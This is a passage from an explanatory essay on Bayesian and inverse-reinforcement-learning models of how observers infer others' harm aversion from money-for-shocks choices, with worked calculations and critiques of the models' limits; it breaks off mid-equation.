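# Inferring other people's moral values from their behaviour: Bayesian reinforcement-learning models and their limits

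## The problem of reading values from actions

Moral inference means forming and revising beliefs about a person's moral character based on what that person does. Psychologists have studied it since the 1940s, at first with written descriptions of people and more recently with mathematical models of learning. The agent is the person making choices, and the observer is the person who watches and draws conclusions from them. The observer cannot see how much the agent cares about other people and has to infer it from the agent's choices, most of which have more than one possible reason behind them.

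In *From shock machines in a basement to a new theory*, Siegel and Crockett describe early experiments at University College London in which volunteers chose whether to give a stranger painful electric shocks for money. They had expected many people to refuse outright, but the average price was about $0.50 per shock. Some volunteers turned down $30 for a single shock, while others chose 20 shocks for $0.10, or half a cent each. Siegel and Crockett caught themselves imagining, as they analysed the data, what a best friend or an ex-boyfriend would charge. They were inferring character from a price, and they realised that they could study this habit in its own right.

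### Decision, judgement and inference

*Modeling Morality in 3‐D* (Yu, Siegel and Crockett, 2018) distinguishes moral decisions, moral judgements and moral inferences, which ordinary talk about morality conflates. Its example is Victoria Soto, the teacher at Sandy Hook Elementary School who in 2012 put herself between a gunman and her pupils. Soto made a moral decision. A reader who thinks she did the right thing makes a moral judgement about her act. If the same reader then draws a conclusion about Soto's general character, that is a moral inference, which also concerns what she would have done on other days.

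Researchers had mostly studied moral decisions with real stakes in a laboratory, moral judgements with hypothetical dilemmas, and moral inferences with written descriptions of people. Yu and colleagues argue that results from such different tasks are hard to compare. Someone who condemns pushing a man off a bridge in a story may or may not draw on the same feeling when refusing to shock a stranger, and a correlation between the two tasks, or the lack of one, would not settle the question. Yu and colleagues propose using the same money-for-shocks choices to study all three. Participants can make the choices themselves, rate how blameworthy somebody else's choices are, or predict what somebody else will choose.

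People's moral choices and the blame they assign are related but don't always match. In work that Yu and colleagues review, people who were more reluctant to hurt others for money also gave more weight to harm when they assigned blame. But in *Hypocritical blame is associated with reduced prosocial motivation* (Contreras-Huerta, Yu and colleagues, 2025), 61 people made shock decisions and then, at least a week later, rated the blame for harmful choices on the same trials, and 97% showed some degree of hypocrisy. The index multiplies a person's blame for a harmful choice by their own probability of making it, so almost anyone who assigns any blame will score above zero. The wide spread of scores is better evidence that people's choices can be inconsistent with what they condemn.

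Judging an act also differs from judging a person, though the distinction is not sharp. According to Uhlmann and Zhu, people give relatively more weight to the harm an act causes when they evaluate the act, and to what it reveals about character when they evaluate the person. A shock hurts the stranger equally whether the agent delivers it for ten cents or thirty dollars, but an observer learns much more about the agent when the payment is ten cents.

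### Running a model of choice backwards

To infer a value from a choice, an observer must assume that the agent has a fairly stable value that guides their choices and that nobody else can see. In the shock experiments, this value is harm aversion, the weight an agent gives to another person's pain against money for the agent. The observer also needs a forward model, a rule that predicts choices from the value. For example, the rule might predict that someone with a given level of harm aversion would probably refuse a particular offer. After seeing a refusal, the observer uses the rule in reverse to work out which levels of harm aversion would have made it likely. In the model that Yu and colleagues describe, observers predict an agent's choices by putting their current guess about the agent's harm aversion into the same equation that describes how people make these choices for themselves.

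Suppose a tenant wants to know whether a new flatmate is considerate. The tenant assumes that a considerate flatmate washes up on 80% of evenings and an inconsiderate one on 20%. These two percentages are the forward model. The tenant's starting belief, or prior, gives each possibility a 50% chance. On the first evening, the flatmate doesn't wash up. The likelihood is the probability of that behaviour if a given hypothesis is true, so it is 20% for a considerate flatmate and 80% for an inconsiderate one. Bayes' rule multiplies each prior by its likelihood and rescales the results so that they add up to 100%. The chance that the flatmate is considerate falls from 50% to 20%. This new belief, the posterior, becomes the prior for the next evening.

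The tenant's change in expectation that evening can also be seen as correcting an error. The tenant had put the chance of a clean pan at 50%, but it was dirty, so the expectation was 50 points too high. This difference between what happened and what the observer expected is the prediction error. The tenant then lowers the chance of a clean pan to 32%. This 18-point change is 36% of the error, and that fraction is the learning rate. If the flatmate leaves the pan dirty again the next night, Bayes' rule changes the expectation by only about 26% of the new error, because the tenant is now less uncertain. Simpler learning models keep the learning rate fixed, regardless of how much the observer already knows.

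Real observers probably do not sort people into two bins as the tenant does. Stanley, Zhang and Lewis (2025), in *Inferring Hidden Motives*, asked people to predict how others would choose between two ways of splitting money. A model in which observers place each chooser on continuous scales of motive captured the predictions better than over 15,000 models that divide choosers into discrete types. Stanley and colleagues also point to a weakness in the whole approach, which is that the likelihood comes from the forward model, so the observer cannot distinguish motives that the forward model does not distinguish. For instance, if the forward model has no separate term for altruism, the observer will interpret plain concern for another person as a dislike of inequality.

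### Two meanings of reinforcement learning

The phrase "reinforcement learning" causes confusion in this field because it can describe either the observer or the agent.

Applied to the observer, reinforcement learning means learning by prediction error. Lockwood and Klein-Flügge (2020), in *Computational modelling of social cognition and behaviour*, give the basic rule that the next expectation equals the current one plus the learning rate times the prediction error. In the standard laboratory task, a person chooses repeatedly between two options that pay out with different probabilities and learns by trial and error which is better. In moral inference, the agent's choice is the outcome the observer learns from. The agent need not be learning anything, and may have decided long ago how much a stranger's pain matters to them.

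In artificial intelligence, reinforcement learning is the problem of finding the actions that bring the most reward for the least cost. Inverse reinforcement learning starts from the actions and infers the reward function, a rule that assigns a value to each state or action and represents what the agent wants. In *Theory of mind as inverse reinforcement learning*, Jara-Ettinger argues that people do something close to this whenever they make sense of each other. The paper gives the example of a friend who fails to turn up for coffee. She may have lost track of time, got the date wrong, or gone to the café's other branch, next to her office, thinking that was the meeting place. Each explanation combines something she wants with something she believes, and the observer has to consider several and weight them by how well they account for her absence. Jara-Ettinger adds that the word "learning"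 can mislead, since the framework also covers agents who already know everything relevant about their world.

Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2017), in *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing*, built a model that infers what a person wants, believes and can see from how that person moves through a space. Computer scientists apply the same logic to artificial agents. *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) presents two Bayesian methods that use recorded behaviour from several groups of agents to estimate what each agent wants for itself and how altruistic it is.

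Models of moral inference usually borrow from both traditions. They assume that the agent weighs money against another person's pain, and that the observer updates a belief about that weighing with each prediction error. When psychologists call such a model "Bayesian reinforcement learning", they are referring to the part that describes how the observer learns.

An observer who repeated whichever responses had worked before, without inferring the agent's values, would have no basis for choosing a response once the situation changed. In *Advantageous and disadvantageous inequality aversion can be taught*, participants watched a teacher who strongly disliked unfair divisions, including those in the teacher's own favour. A model in which participants inferred the teacher's preferences described their learning better than simple reinforcement learning did. A follow-up experiment tested whether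 what they had learned carried over to other unequal divisions, and its results supported the preference-inference model.

### From written descriptions to measured choices

For most of its history, research on impressions of character used sentences describing what someone did. Kim, Theriault and colleagues (2022) quote a typical sequence in which Laura translates for a foreigner in a restaurant, gives money to charity, then heckles a woman speaking on human rights. Participants rate Laura, read more, and rate her again. Siegel's *Computational Mechanisms of Moral Inference* traces this research back to Solomon Asch, who proposed in 1946 that some pieces of information weigh more than others and that an overall impression is not simply the sum of its parts.

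People seem to give bad deeds more weight than good ones when they judge someone's morality, a tendency psychologists call the negativity bias. In a 1986 study by Reeder and Coovert, which Siegel describes, participants read about a person who did either very good things ("Donated time to take blind children to the park") or very bad ones ("Hit a child for no reason"), and rated that person's morality from 1 to 9. They then read about one more deed of the opposite kind. A bad deed after good ones changed the rating more than a good deed after bad ones.

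Skowronski and Carlston offered the most influential explanation in the late 1980s. They argued that bad people often behave well but good people rarely behave badly, so a bad deed is more diagnostic, meaning that it is much more likely from one kind of person than from the other. Suppose 90% of good people and 60% of bad people would help a colleague move house, while one good person in 1,000 and one bad person in 20 would steal from the colleague. An observer who knows these rates and starts at even odds should put the chance that someone is good at 60% after seeing them help, or at about 2% after seeing them steal instead. Bayes' rule therefore gives the theft more weight than the help, even if the observer has no special sensitivity to evil.

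Judgements of ability support this reading, because there the asymmetry is reversed and an impressive performance is more informative than a poor one. In *Diagnostic value underlies asymmetric updating of impressions*, Mende-Siedlecki, Baron and Todorov attribute both patterns to people giving more weight to behaviour they think is infrequent.

The classic items were extreme. Siegel remarks that meeting both of Reeder and Coovert's behaviours in the same person would be almost unbelievable. *Judgments of warmth and competence in a computerized paradigm* used everyday behaviours, one at a time, and found that cold acts moved ratings of warmth no more than warm acts did. (Warmth is related to morality but is a different trait.) *You are fair, but I expect you to also behave unfairly* poses a bigger problem for the diagnosticity account. It reports that with moderate traits and behaviours, people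 expected a moral person to act out of character more often than an immoral person would, which is the reverse of Skowronski and Carlston's premise. The weight people give to bad deeds seems to depend a good deal on which deeds the experimenter picks.

If observers revise their beliefs about bad people differently, they may learn differently about them, or the experimenter may have given them stronger evidence. Studies that describe behaviour in sentences can hardly separate these explanations, because nobody can say exactly how much more "hit a child" reveals than "gave money to charity". Experimenters can calculate how much choices between money and shocks reveal. In *Beliefs about bad people are volatile*, Siegel, Mathys and colleagues (2018) used an equation to generate the choices of a more and a less harm-averse agent, and matched the two sequences for how much they revealed. As a check,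 they simulated an ideal Bayesian observer, which learns as well as the task allows, and it learned equally well about both agents. Any difference in how human observers learned about the two agents therefore had to come from the observers rather than the evidence.

The new method also tracked beliefs over a long run of choices, whereas older studies had usually measured a single change of mind. It recorded how unsure people were, both by asking them and by estimating it from their predictions. A rating of niceness alone would miss this, because two observers may agree that an agent is fairly selfish while one is nearly certain and the other is guessing. However, this precision depends on a narrow idea of morality, since Siegel and colleagues used harm aversion in one kind of trade as their measure of moral character.

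With tools like these, researchers can study what observers initially expect of other people's values, how fast they change their minds, and whether they do so as Bayes' rule requires. When the observers' conclusions can be trusted is a separate question. Stanley and colleagues note that the same split of money can come from generosity, guilt, a wish to come out ahead or indifference, and in some settings even unlimited observation would not single out one set of values. Nor is it clear how well values inferred in one situation predict behaviour in another. Contreras-Huerta and colleagues also measured how willing their participants were to make the effort of squeezing a handle to earn money for a stranger. This willingness was barely related to harm aversion in the shock task (a correlation of 0.10, not statistically significant). A sample of 61 could easily miss a modest link, but an observer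 who had seen only the choices about shocks would have had little basis for guessing who would make the effort.

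## Harm aversion measured as money per unit of pain

The shock experiments express harm aversion as a price. On each trial, the agent picks between a more harmful option, which brings the agent more money and another person more shocks, and a less harmful option with less of both. The model ignores the totals and looks only at the differences between the options, where Δm is the extra money and Δs the number of extra shocks. Siegel and colleagues give the value of the more harmful option, relative to the other, as

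V = (1 − κ)Δm − κΔs

Here κ (kappa) is the agent's harm aversion. An agent with κ = 0 takes any extra money, however many shocks come with it. As κ approaches 1, the agent gives up increasingly large sums to avoid delivering a single shock.

People do not always choose the option they value more, so a second equation turns V into the probability of choosing the more harmful option:

P(harm) = 1 / (1 + exp(−βV))

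The parameter β is the agent's choice consistency. An agent with β = 0 picks at random, while one with a very large β takes the harmful option whenever V is above zero and refuses it whenever V is below zero.

Siegel and colleagues simulated a "bad" agent with κ = 0.3 and a "good" agent with κ = 0.7. Oxford University's *Most people would rather profit by harming themselves instead of others* includes a choice between 7 shocks for £10 and 10 shocks for £15, so the second option adds £5 and 3 shocks. For the bad agent, V = 0.7 × 5 − 0.3 × 3 = 2.6, and for the good agent, V = 0.3 × 5 − 0.7 × 3 = −0.6. If β is 1, the bad agent takes the £15 about 93% of the time and the good agent about 35%. Siegel and colleagues set β to 100 in their first study, which makes the bad agent practically certain to take the £15 and the good agent practically certain to refuse it.

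An agent is indifferent when V = 0, which happens when (1 − κ)Δm = κΔs. Rearranging this gives the extra money per extra shock at which the agent could go either way:

Δm/Δs = κ/(1 − κ)

| Harm aversion (κ) | Indifference price per shock |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | £0.11 |
| 0.3 (bad agent) | £0.43 |
| 0.5 | £1.00 |
| 0.7 (good agent) | £2.33 |
| 0.9 | £9.00 |
| 0.95 | £19.00 |

(Siegel and colleagues report £2.40 for the good agent, slightly more than the equation gives.) The price per shock rises steeply near the top of the κ scale. The volunteer who turned down $30 for one shock must have a κ above 0.96, and the one who gave 20 shocks for $0.10 must have a κ of about 0.005 or less. The largest money difference in Siegel and colleagues' task was just under £20, so the task could not distinguish an agent who would want £25 per shock from one who would want £250.

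### A higher price for a stranger's pain

The equation comes from experiments on how people make these choices themselves. In 2014 Crockett and colleagues at University College London and Oxford recruited 160 adults and randomly made half of them deciders and half receivers. According to Oxford University, everyone received sample shocks matched to their own pain threshold, and deciders knew that the receiver's shocks would match the receiver's threshold. Each decider then sat alone at a computer and made 150 to 160 choices, with up to 20 shocks and £20 at stake in each. The shocks were for the decider in half the choices and for the receiver in the other half, but the decider always kept the money. Deciders never learned who their receiver was, and they knew that their choices would stay secret and that one choice would be carried out.

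On average, deciders gave up 20p per shock to spare themselves and 40p per shock to spare the receiver. They wanted 30p to add a shock for themselves and 50p to add one for the receiver. Researchers call this pattern hyperaltruism and measure it by subtracting a person's κ for their own pain from their κ for another's. The name suggests more altruism than the data show, because the sums are small and the same deciders donated only about 20% when they could give some of their winnings to charity.

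Fifty pence per shock corresponds to a κ of about 0.33, so the average decider was much closer to the simulated agent labelled bad than to the one labelled good. The label "bad" describes how that agent compares with the other one, and it might also fit ordinary volunteers.

Deciders wanted 10p more to add a shock than they would pay to remove one, whoever received it. The equation above cannot produce this gap, because it gives a shock the same value whether it is added or removed. Crockett, Siegel and colleagues (2015), in *Dissociable Effects of Serotonin and Dopamine on the Valuation of Harm*, used a fuller version that gives more weight to losing money than to gaining the same amount, and more weight to adding shocks than to removing the same number. This version correctly predicted 84% of choices in one experiment and 85% in another.

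Crockett and colleagues also suggest that hyperaltruism may come partly from uncertainty. Deciders know how bad a shock feels to them but can only guess how bad it feels to a stranger, so they may choose more cautiously for the stranger. People hesitated longer when the shocks were for someone else, and the most hyperaltruistic people slowed down the most, which fits this explanation. If it is right, κ partly measures caution about an unknown person's pain, and that caution might shrink if the decider knew the receiver well.

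An independent group found the same pattern with a different task. In *Harm to self outweighs benefit to others in moral decision making*, Volz, Welborn and colleagues (2017) asked 63 people to accept or reject offers that paired money with shocks. Participants accepted fewer offers when they would get the money and a stranger the shocks than when they would get both. They were even less willing to take shocks themselves to earn money for the stranger. The two tendencies were unrelated, so someone who gave up a lot of money to spare a stranger might refuse even a mild shock for that stranger's benefit. Crockett's task never offered this second kind of choice, so κ gives no information about it.

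### Dislike of the pain or distaste for the money

Hyperaltruism could arise in two ways that κ alone cannot distinguish. If a person values a pound earned without hurting anyone else at 1 unit and counts a shock to themselves as 0.2 units of harm, their price for taking the shock is 20p. Their price for shocking a stranger will be 40p if they count the stranger's shock as 0.4 units of harm. It will also be 40p if they still count the shock as 0.2 units but value a pound earned by hurting someone at only half a unit. The indifference price depends on the ratio of the weight on harm to the weight on money, and both changes double that ratio.

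Yu and colleagues describe a 2017 brain-imaging study by Crockett's group that tried to separate these explanations. If hyperaltruistic people find others' pain especially unpleasant, then the more hyperaltruistic someone is, the more strongly their pain-responsive brain regions should respond to a stranger's pain relative to their own. If they instead discount money earned by shocking a stranger, regions that respond to profit should respond less to that money. The second prediction held. In hyperaltruistic people, the dorsal striatum, part of the brain's valuation network, responded less to money from shocking others than to money from shocking themselves. The insula and anterior cingulate cortex responded to the prospect of pain, but the strength of that response did not predict who was hyperaltruistic. Nor did activity anywhere else in the brain that distinguished others' pain from the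 decider's own.

Yu and colleagues call this strong evidence that people devalue ill-gotten gains. The positive finding is fairly persuasive, but the negative one is weaker. The analysis covered only 28 people, and for the anterior cingulate cortex the data were compatible with correlations from modestly negative to moderately positive. Empathy for pain could therefore have played some part that the analysis didn't detect.

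Volz and colleagues' experiment bears on the same question, although they designed it for another purpose. In one condition, the stranger received both the shocks and the money, so participants did not profit from the stranger's pain. If distaste for such profit fully explained harm aversion, participants should have accepted these offers more often than offers in which they received the money themselves. The acceptance rates did not differ significantly, but p was 0.06, so the result rules out little.

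The distinction hardly matters for predicting choices between money and shocks, but it matters a great deal for an observer's conclusions about character. Someone who dislikes taking money earned by hurting others but feels little about their pain might behave much worse when no money changes hands, for example by ignoring a stranger who has already been hurt.

### Straight lines and arbitrary units

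The equation is linear in both money and pain. The twentieth shock counts as much as the first, and an extra pound is worth the same to an agent already offered £18 as to one offered £2. Real preferences are probably nonlinear. In *Social redistribution of pain and money*, people who could reallocate painful stimuli between themselves and others tended to even them out, and their choices implied that each further increase in inequality mattered more to them than the last. Several took more than half of the pain themselves. Participants also evened out money, but less generously. An agent with these preferences would accept fairly little money to give the receiver one extra shock when the receiver faced few, but would require much more when the receiver already faced many. A model with a single κ would average over the two amounts and get both somewhat wrong.

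The value of κ also depends on the unit of money. The bad agent's price of £0.43 per shock gives a κ of 0.3 if the experimenter counts in pounds and about 0.98 if the experimenter counts in pence, although the agent would behave the same way. Siegel and colleagues ran their first study in pounds and the later ones in dollars but kept the same two values of κ, so the bad agent went from charging 43 pence per shock to charging 43 cents. This doesn't affect comparisons between the good and bad agents within a study, since both face the same currency and the same kind of shock. But a κ of 0.5 means only that the agent trades one shock for one unit of the experimenter's chosen currency, not that the agent is halfway to perfect goodness.

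Matching shocks to each person's pain threshold makes them roughly comparable across people, but a shock in one laboratory may not equal a shock in another, and neither is much like the harms people do each other outside the laboratory. Siegel and colleagues acknowledge that their shocks were painful but not dangerous, and that their results may not extend to assault or murder.

### How stable is it?

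Past choices predict future ones only if κ is stable, and a single dose of a drug can change it. Crockett and colleagues gave 89 healthy volunteers either a placebo or citalopram, an antidepressant that raises serotonin activity, and had them make 172 choices when the drug was at its peak. The price of shocking a stranger was 44p in the placebo group and 73p in the citalopram group. The price of shocking oneself was also higher on citalopram, at 60p compared with 35p, although the drug did not change people's pain thresholds. In a second experiment, levodopa, which raises dopamine levels, reduced the difference between the two prices. Both experiments compared different groups of people, and the evidence that citalopram raised the price of a stranger's pain was only moderately strong (p = 0.028). Still, the results suggest that κ reflects a person's present state as well as their character.

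Hyperaltruism also depends on whether the decider stands to gain or lose money. In *Oxytocin restores context-specific hyperaltruistic preference* (Zhang, Ni and Li, 2025), 80 people made 240 choices each. In half of the choices, the more painful option earned the decider more money, as in the earlier experiments. In the other half, it reduced the decider's loss. People were clearly hyperaltruistic with gains, but with losses, κ for others was no longer reliably higher than κ for themselves, and they chose the more painful option more often overall. People may therefore be more willing to cause someone pain to avoid losing money than to gain it.

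Zhang and colleagues then estimated the effects of money and shocks separately. Moving from gains to losses removed the extra weight that people gave to a stranger's shocks, but it did not significantly change how differently they treated money depending on who received the shocks. This seems to conflict with the imaging study, which traced hyperaltruism to the money. Both could be right if hyperaltruism comes partly from valuing money less when it is earned by harming others and partly from a concern about causing pain that varies with the setting.

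In a second, preregistered experiment, participants took either a placebo or a nasal spray of oxytocin, a hormone linked to social bonding. Oxytocin restored hyperaltruism in the loss condition and made people more likely to see the task as one of harming others. However, a reviewer whose comments appear with *Oxytocin restores context-specific hyperaltruistic preference* pointed out that, compared with placebo, oxytocin did not increase how often people chose the less painful option for others. Hyperaltruism is the difference between how much people spare others and how much they spare themselves, so it can grow because people spare themselves less, even if they are no kinder to strangers.

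Larger differences appear between what people do and what they say they would do. In *What we say and what we do*, FeldmanHall, Mobbs and colleagues (2012) gave 20 people £20 each and let them spend up to £1 on each of 20 trials to weaken or prevent a shock to another person. At the end, participants could multiply what they had left by up to ten. They watched the other person's hand react on a video they believed was live, but it was a recording and the victim was working with the experimenters. Another 26 people read a description of the situation and said what they would do. The first group kept £12.52 on average, while the second said they would keep £1.53. Everyone in the first group kept some money, but only 7% of the second group said they would.

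Besides whether the money was real, the two groups differed in how they made their choices. One group made 20 separate decisions with a partner they had met, while the other answered a question about a bare written scenario. When FeldmanHall and colleagues added more context to the hypothetical version in a follow-up study, the answers moved closer to real behaviour, so part of the gap probably comes from how little the scenario gave people to imagine. Still, of 88 people surveyed beforehand, 74% wrongly predicted that participants would be less willing to hurt someone when the choice was real. An observer who shared that expectation would start with the wrong forward model.

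Some patterns in real choices also appear in hypothetical ones. *Prosocial Behavior Is Associated With Transdiagnostic Markers of Affective Sensitivity* reports an online task in which people imagined trading money against shocks in a laboratory. They chose the less harmful option on 46% of trials when a stranger would receive the shocks and on 37% when they would receive the shocks themselves. Hypothetical choices may therefore show which of two harms a person minds more, even if they poorly predict how much the person would actually pay.

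Contreras-Huerta and colleagues found that people who blamed others for choices they would make themselves were less willing to work for a stranger's benefit, especially when the work was easy and the reward high. They also squeezed the handle less hard when they did agree to help. Their willingness to work for themselves was largely unchanged. The pattern held after controlling for harm aversion, so comparing a person's blame with their conduct revealed something that κ alone did not. Yet an earlier analysis of the same participants found that those with more hypocritical blame felt more conflict and guilt while making shock decisions. Some of them seem to have held a standard and failed to meet it. Their κ reflects only the failure, so an observer who took a low κ as proof of indifference would misjudge them.

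### Morality beyond harm

Yu and colleagues defend harm aversion as a starting point because avoiding harm to others is a widely shared moral principle, and they cite research in which harm accounts for most of people's everyday moral experiences. Some theorists hold that harm is the essence of all morality, while others treat it as one of several foundations. Wasserman, Chakroff and colleagues (2017) note that earlier studies found brain regions that distinguish between moral domains. If fairness and loyalty are separate from harm, an agent with a high κ could still cheat at work or abandon friends in trouble, and the shock task would never reveal it. Loyalty hardly comes up in the task because the receiver is an anonymous stranger.

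At least one experiment has measured aversion to dishonesty separately from aversion to harm. *Neural basis of corruption in power-holders* reports a bribery task whose model gives one weight to the wrong of conniving with a briber and another to the harm done to a third party. People accepted bribes less often than otherwise comparable honest offers, and were especially reluctant when the bribe also hurt somebody. A model with only a harm term could not explain why people turn down a bribe that hurts no one. Such terms are easy to add, and Yu and colleagues say their approach could extend to other moral domains, but each new weight gives the observer one more thing to infer from the same choices.

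Duties are harder to represent in this model. Many people regard certain values as non-negotiable. According to *The Dark Side of Moral Conviction*, anthropologists call these sacred values and economists call them protected values. Someone may believe, for example, that hurting a person for money is wrong whatever the sum. If κ is below 1, a large enough payment always outweighs the shocks, so only κ = 1 could describe this person. But the money term then vanishes, leaving V = −Δs. Someone with κ = 1 would not care whether they received £20 or nothing even when nobody gets hurt, and would give up any sum to prevent one shock. Neither follows from a duty not to harm people for profit.

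The task design makes this worse. In the choice between 7 shocks for £10 and 10 shocks for £15, both options pay the decider for hurting the receiver. A person who objects to any such trade has no acceptable option, but the model still uses whichever one they pick to estimate κ, as if it showed how much money they would accept per extra shock.

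## What a single choice reveals about harm aversion

In the shock task, an observer sees the offer and the agent's answer and must infer κ from them. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose that κ can only be 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 or 0.9, and that the observer initially considers all five equally likely and takes the agent's choice consistency, β, to be 1. Before seeing a choice, the observer's average estimate of κ is therefore 0.50.

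### Two choices worked through

The agent accepts an extra £5 for 5 extra shocks. An agent with κ = 0.1 values this offer at V = 0.9 × 5 − 0.1 × 5 = 4 and would accept it 98% of the time. One with κ = 0.5 is indifferent and would accept half the time, and one with κ = 0.9 would accept only 2% of the time. The chance of acceptance across all five types is 0.50, so Bayes' rule raises the probability of κ = 0.1 from 0.2 to 0.2 × 0.98 / 0.50, or about 0.39. The average κ falls from 0.50 to 0.28.

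The agent then refuses £2 for 8 extra shocks, and the observer updates the new belief in the same way.

| κ | Chance of accepting £5 for 5 shocks | Belief after acceptance | Chance of refusing £2 for 8 shocks | Belief after refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.98 | 0.39 | 0.27 | 0.17 |
| 0.3 | 0.88 | 0.35 | 0.73 | 0.42 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.95 | 0.31 |
| 0.7 | 0.12 | 0.05 | 0.99 | 0.08 |
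| 0.9 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.01 |

The average rises modestly, to 0.37, but the shape of the distribution also changes. Before the choice, the observer thought the agent most likely hardly cared about the stranger's pain. That possibility has lost more than half its probability, because such an agent would usually have taken the £2. The observer now thinks κ is probably 0.3 or 0.5.

### Which offers are worth watching

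Suppose the agent had instead been offered £19 for a single shock and accepted. Agents with a κ of 0.1, 0.3 or 0.5 would practically always accept, an agent with 0.7 would accept 99% of the time, and one with 0.9 would accept 73% of the time. An observer who started from equal odds would lower their average estimate of κ only from 0.50 to 0.48. An observer who had already seen the other two choices would lower it by less than 0.01.

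A refusal of the £19 would raise the observer's estimate from 0.50 to 0.89. But the observer should expect a refusal only about one time in 18, so the offer is a poor test overall. On average, it moves the estimate by about 0.04, while the offer of £5 for 5 shocks moves it by about 0.22 whichever way the agent answers.

An offer is most informative when its price per shock lies near the boundary between the types the observer still considers plausible. The first offer, at £1 per shock, divides the five types near the middle. After the agent accepts it, the observer assigns about 75% probability to κ = 0.1 and κ = 0.3 combined. The second offer separates these two types well because it pays 25p per shock, the price at which an agent with κ = 0.2 would be indifferent. The same reasoning applies to the simulated agents from the shock experiments, whose choices were almost free of noise. The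 bad agent and the good one would respond differently only to offers between about £0.43 and £2.33 per shock.

A smaller offer also reveals less. Accepting £1 for one shock implies the same price per shock as accepting £5 for five, but it lowers the average only to 0.42. With so little at stake, V is close to zero for every type, so agents with different values will often give the same answer.

### How much noise to assume

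All these updates depend on the β the observer assumes. If the observer thinks the agent chooses very erratically and sets β to 0.1, seeing the agent accept £5 for 5 shocks lowers the average κ only to 0.46. With β = 0, the observer learns nothing from the choice. With β = 100, the choice lowers the average to 0.26 and almost rules out κ = 0.7 and κ = 0.9.

After the second choice, observers who assume β = 100 and β = 1 both reach an average κ of about 0.37. However, the observer who assumes β = 100 is practically certain that κ is 0.3 or 0.5, while the other still gives a 26% chance to the remaining three values. This confidence can mislead the observer if the agent is noisier than assumed. For example, an agent with κ = 0.7 and β = 1 accepts £5 for 5 shocks 12% of the time. If the agent accepted this offer once and then refused it, the observer who assumed β = 100 would conclude that κ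 is 0.5, because only an indifferent agent would plausibly give both answers.

The amount of noise that real observers assume in other people's choices is hard to measure. Stanley and colleagues fitted a noise parameter for each person who predicted someone else's choices, but they point out that a high value could mean either that the predictor thought the chooser was erratic or that the predictor's own answers were erratic.

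### Do people reason like this?

The best evidence that people invert choices in roughly this way comes from research on simpler preferences. Jern, Lucas and Kemp (2017), in *People learn other people's preferences through inverse decision-making*, gave 85 students a set of 47 cards, each showing a person's choice and the options they rejected. About half the students saw choices between bags of candy and ranked the cards by how strongly each choice suggested that the person liked one particular candy, X. The others saw choices between sets of electric shocks to different parts of the chooser's own body and ranked the cards by how well the chooser seemed to tolerate shock X.

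The model used the same kind of choice rule as the shock task and inverted it with Bayes' rule. None of its parameters were fitted to the students' answers, yet its ranking correlated with their average ranking at 0.98 for candy and 0.90 for shocks. The students thought taking X alone over four other single candies was the strongest evidence of liking X. Taking a bag of X and three other candies over a bag with just one candy was weak evidence, since most people would prefer four candies to one.

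Jern and colleagues also tested models that left out part of Bayes' rule. One considered only how likely a choice would be if the chooser liked X best, and ignored how likely it would be otherwise. Its rankings ran in the wrong direction, with correlations of −0.51 for candy and −0.28 for shocks. An observer who reasoned this way in the shock task would treat accepting £19 for one shock as strong evidence of selfishness, because a selfish agent would be sure to accept. Another model ranked choices by how surprising they were overall. Its correlations were higher, at 0.74 and 0.59, but still well below the full model's.

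In a second experiment, 160 people online compared pairs of choices, including one that an older theory could not resolve. Darren Newtson had proposed in 1974 that a choice is stronger evidence of liking X when the chosen option has fewer other attractions, and also when the rejected options have more. These two rules conflict if one person picks X alone over two other single candies and another picks X plus a second candy over two bags of two. The Bayesian model treats the first person's choice as slightly stronger evidence of liking X, and the participants also favoured the first person.

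Individual students varied around these averages. In the shock condition, a simple rule using one feature of the choice, such as how many shocks the person took, described 21 of 39 students better than the Bayesian model did, though the rule had the advantage of being fitted to each student's answers. In the candy condition, a simple rule needed at least four features to match the model for most students. The evidence for full Bayesian inversion is therefore weaker for choices about pain, which matter most here. Because the choosers took the shocks themselves, the students were judging the choosers' tolerance of shocks rather than their concern for other people.

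A third experiment tested whether people assume any noise in others' choices. If a person always takes the option they value most, seeing them make the same choice three times should be no more informative than seeing it once. But the 30 participants treated repeated choices as stronger evidence, and in all eight comparisons their judgments matched the noisy model rather than the one in which people never err. In the worked example, a second acceptance of £5 for 5 shocks would likewise lower the average from 0.28 to 0.23. Jern and colleagues add that people would probably not expect noise in every choice. For example, hardly anyone would expect a stranger to occasionally pick $10 over $20.

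Young children also seem to consider what else a person could have chosen. In *The Child as Econometrician*, Lucas, Griffiths and colleagues (2014) applied a similar model to an earlier experiment in which 3- and 4-year-olds watched a squirrel puppet take five red discs from a box of toys. The box held only red discs, half red discs and half blue flowers, or 18% red discs and 82% blue flowers. The children then chose the toy they thought Squirrel liked from a red disc, a blue flower and a yellow cylinder. Over two rounds, the average number of times they picked the type of toy Squirrel had taken was 0.96 when the box held only that type, 1.29 when half the toys were that type, and 1.67 when 18% were.

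The results make sense if the children considered how likely a puppet with no preference would be to make the same five picks. Such a puppet would have had to take five discs from the first box, but would have done so only about one time in 32 from the second and one time in 5,300 from the third. The children picked the disc slightly more often than chance even after the first box, when they had learned nothing according to the model. Lucas and colleagues note that this difference was not statistically significant, but suggest that the children may have thought Squirrel could have declined to take anything. The same question arises in the shock task, where agents cannot turn down both options.

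Another experiment separates the strength of a preference from the number of choices. A puppet chose toy A over toy C five times out of five, and toy B over toy C seven times out of ten. Although the puppet had picked B more often in total, 86% of the 31 preschoolers said it would prefer A to B. The children appear to have judged by how consistently the puppet chose each toy.

*A Rational Framework for Group-Based Selective Social Learning* (Taylor-Davies, Bramley and Lucas, 2025) found that adults in a virtual decision task inferred others' preferences from their behaviour and used those inferences to decide whom to copy. The paper gives the example of a vegan in a restaurant, who has little reason to copy a committed carnivore, however well the carnivore knows the menu.

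### What hesitation adds

A choice shows which option the agent preferred, but not how strongly they preferred it. The time the agent took can help, because people usually decide more slowly between options they value about equally. Gates, Callaway and colleagues (2021), in *A rational model of people's inferences about others' preferences*, explain this with the drift diffusion model, a standard model of quick decisions. The decider gathers noisy evidence for each option and chooses one when the balance of evidence in its favour reaches a threshold. This happens quickly if one option is much better, but takes longer if the two are nearly tied, because the balance keeps shifting back and forth.

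This model can extend the worked example. In its simplest form, set up to produce the same choice probabilities as before, the likelihood that an agent accepts an offer after t seconds is proportional to

exp(V/2 − V²t/8T)

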